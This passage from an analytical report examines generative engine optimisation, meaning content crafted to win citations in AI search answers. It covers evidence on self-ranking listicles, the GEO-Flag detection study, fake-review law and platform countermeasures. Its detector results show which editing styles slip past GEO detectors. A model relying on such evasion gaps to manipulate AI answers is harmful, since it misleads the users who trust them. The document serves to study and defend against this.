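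Google's log lists three spam updates after the clarification, starting on 24 June, 18 August and 24 September. There had been one in March, and only one in all of 2025. Since March, the gap between updates has shrunk from 92 days to 55 and then 37. More frequent updates could mean that Google is catching more spam or that there is more to catch. Google called the June update "a normal spam update" (Search Engine Roundtable, 2026) and published no list of targets for the August one (PPC Land, 2026), so outsiders cannot tell how much either had to do with AI answers.

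Most of the evidence about what these measures have achieved concerns lists in which a company ranks its own product first. Search Engine Land's *Google may be cracking down on self-promotional ‘best of’ listicles* describes software companies that used many such lists and lost 30% to 50% of their search visibility in January 2026. These companies also tended to mass-produce other pages, some with AI, so the lists may not have caused the drop. Grow and Convert, a marketing agency, says evidence from dozens of its clients contradicts the idea of a crackdown on lists.

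For *Why Calling Yourself the Best Could Be Helping Your Competitors Win*, the SEO consultant Lily Ray collected Google's AI Overviews for 100 business software searches on three dates between April and June 2026. The Overviews cited self-promotional lists 323 times, but in 224 of those cases (69%) they did not recommend the company that had published the list. They often recommended competitors named in it.

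Ray concludes that Google now separates the pages it cites from the brands it recommends. This may be right, but the figure does not show that the lists failed. Google recommended the companies in the other 31% of cases, and Ray has no comparison group to show how often it would have recommended them without the lists. Publishing a list would have roughly tripled their chances if that rate was 10%, but reduced them if it was 50%.

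Figures from other periods suggest that lists may be losing influence. Peec AI's *Self-promotional listicles analysis* covered 232,000 citations in several AI systems between December 2025 and February 2026 and found no decline in the share of such lists. By October, Ray's figure for brands left out of the recommendation had risen to 83%, according to *Google AI Overviews cut self-ranking listicle citations 38%, Lily Ray finds* (Rijo, 2026). These results would fit a change in the spring or summer of 2026, but the two companies' samples differ. Most of these numbers also come from consultants and vendors who sell advice on AI search, and Google has published no measure of its own.

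### Why optimised pages are hard to detect

A platform could try to detect GEO from the text of a page. Chu, Leng and colleagues (2026) tested this on 3,200 texts in *GEO-Flag*. They took articles written before October 2022, when nobody was writing for AI search, and made AI-polished and AI-written versions without GEO. They also rewrote human-written and AI-written articles using eight families of GEO methods. A good detector should flag the GEO versions and ignore ordinary AI writing.

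The best existing detector had an F1 score of 0.880. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged pages that really are optimised) with recall (the share of optimised pages that the detector flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A perfect detector scores 1, but a detector that flagged every text in this test would have scored 0.770. The overall scores also don't show the large differences between GEO methods. The table shows the share of optimised texts that four detectors caught.

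| Detector | Heavy rewriting aimed at rankings | Sparse edits | Edits by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 99% | 15% | 4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 99% | 27% | 7% |
| Pangram, which detects AI writing | 100% | 77% | 50% |
| A classifier based on word frequencies | 91% | 42% | 70% |

Sparse edits are hard to detect because most of the text stays the same. Some detectors seem to rely on the usual signs of AI writing, which edits by people lack. Judging by its scores, Pangram wrongly flagged about 81% of ordinary AI-written articles, compared with 4% of human-written ones, so a platform that used it to punish GEO would mostly be punishing AI writing.

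Chu and colleagues trained a better detector by showing it pairs of texts. Here z is the score the detector gives a text, and training tries to reduce both of these penalties:

penalty for a GEO pair = max(0, 2 − (z of optimised text − z of original))

penalty for a polished pair = |z of polished text − z of original|

If GEO raises a text's score from −1 to 0.5, the rise of 1.5 is 0.5 short of the required 2, so the penalty is 0.5. If ordinary polishing raises the score from −1 to −0.2, the penalty is the full rise of 0.8. The detector thus learns to respond to GEO edits and ignore polishing. Training this way raised one model's F1 score from 0.862 to 0.944.

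Chu and colleagues then ran the improved detector on 10,095 pages that Google Search or Gemini had returned for 1,000 real queries. It flagged 8.9% of the pages. Among pages with a known modification date, the share flagged rose from 7.0% for those modified in 2024 to 16.4% for those modified in 2026. They call these figures estimates because nobody knows which pages were optimised.

Part of that rise could come from the spread of AI writing. The detector's test scores imply that it wrongly flags about 12% of ordinary AI-written texts and 1% of human-written ones. Out of every 1,000 ordinary pages, the detector would wrongly flag about 19 if AI wrote 100 of them and about 52 if AI wrote 400, even if nobody had used GEO.

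Even a perfect GEO detector would not reliably detect deception. It would flag an honest shop that had rewritten its product descriptions to win citations, and it could miss a false review written without GEO techniques.

### Fake-review laws in the United States and Britain

Laws against fake reviews can reach the business that benefits. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer law, brought several cases under its general powers before it had a specific rule:

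| Company | Alleged conduct | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| Cure Encapsulations (2019) | Paid for fake Amazon reviews of a weight-loss supplement | $50,000 of a $12.8 million judgment, with the rest suspended |
| Fashion Nova (2022) | Held back reviews with fewer than four stars | $4.2 million |
| The Bountiful Company (2023) | Merged Amazon listings so that new products appeared to have older products' reviews | $600,000 |
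| Roomster (2023) | Bought fake reviews of its room-rental service | $1.6 million of more than $47 million in judgments and penalties, with the rest suspended |

Companies can pay far less than the announced penalties, because courts may suspend a judgment that a company cannot afford. Cure Encapsulations paid about 0.4% of its judgment. A company that expected fake reviews to bring in $200,000, and thought it had a 10% chance of paying $50,000, would face an expected penalty of only $5,000.

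An FTC rule that took effect in October 2024 bans buying or selling fake reviews, including those written by AI, and allows a penalty of more than $50,000 for each violation. It also forbids businesses from passing off review sites they control as independent, which could cover some planted "best product" lists. In December 2025, the FTC sent warning letters to ten companies about possible violations.

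In Britain, a ban on fake reviews took effect in April 2025. Sites that publish reviews must take reasonable steps to prevent and remove fakes, and the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover without going to court. Platforms therefore have a financial reason to act even when fake reviews bring them business.

The CMA had already obtained promises from platforms under older law. In 2021, Facebook removed 16,000 groups that traded fake reviews, though sellers can set up new ones. In January 2025, Google agreed to put warnings on the profiles of British businesses that had boosted their ratings with fake reviews, and to remove all reviews from repeat offenders' profiles for at least six months. Amazon made similar commitments in June 2025, including bans for offending sellers.

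A restaurant can buy new fake reviews in a day, but it cannot easily abandon its name, address and customers. Losing its genuine reviews could therefore hurt it more than losing the fake ones. However, a rival could buy obvious fakes for the restaurant to get it punished, so a platform would need to find out who paid.

Takedowns can also come too late to stop sellers from benefiting. In *The Market for Fake Reviews* (2022), Sherry He, Brett Hollenbeck and Davide Proserpio tracked Amazon products whose sellers had sought fake reviews on Facebook. Amazon deleted many of the reviews, but after an average of more than 100 days. By then, the sellers had already had a temporary rise in ratings and sales. None of these cases shows how much fake reviewing the newer rules have prevented.

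### What is hard to replace

Measures have worked best where they removed something an operator needed and could not quickly get back:

| Measure | What the operator must replace | Evidence of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking card payments | A bank willing to serve it | Some counterfeit-software sellers closed, and others lost sales |
| Penalising a business's profile | Its identity and genuine reviews | No good measurement yet |
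| Demoting an established website | A reputation built over years | Large losses for some companies, with disputed causes |
| Closing accounts | New accounts | Weak deterrent while accounts are cheap, since the GEO network regularly replaces its own |
| Seizing web addresses | A new address | Counterfeit shops often moved |
| Discouraging ranked lists | A new format | Ranking titles fell, but the number of active accounts did not |

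Accounts usable for promotion would be scarcer if assistants gave little weight to those that hadn't first published ordinary content for a year. None of the network's main Bilibili accounts had done so. An agency would have to prepare accounts a year ahead and risk losing that work each time a platform closed one. Checking only the registration date would be less effective, because the network already used 250 accounts that were registered long ago but first posted in 2024 or later. Honest new writers would also have to wait under this rule.

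Platforms could also start with the busiest accounts. Of the accounts studied, 116 (5.8%) published 27.5% of the promotional articles, or about 1,100 each, six times the average for the rest. Closing them would force the network to rebuild a large part of its output, which it could do if new accounts remained cheap. Requiring a verified business identity for accounts that publish promotion would make rebuilding harder, unless the agency could borrow or buy other people's identities.
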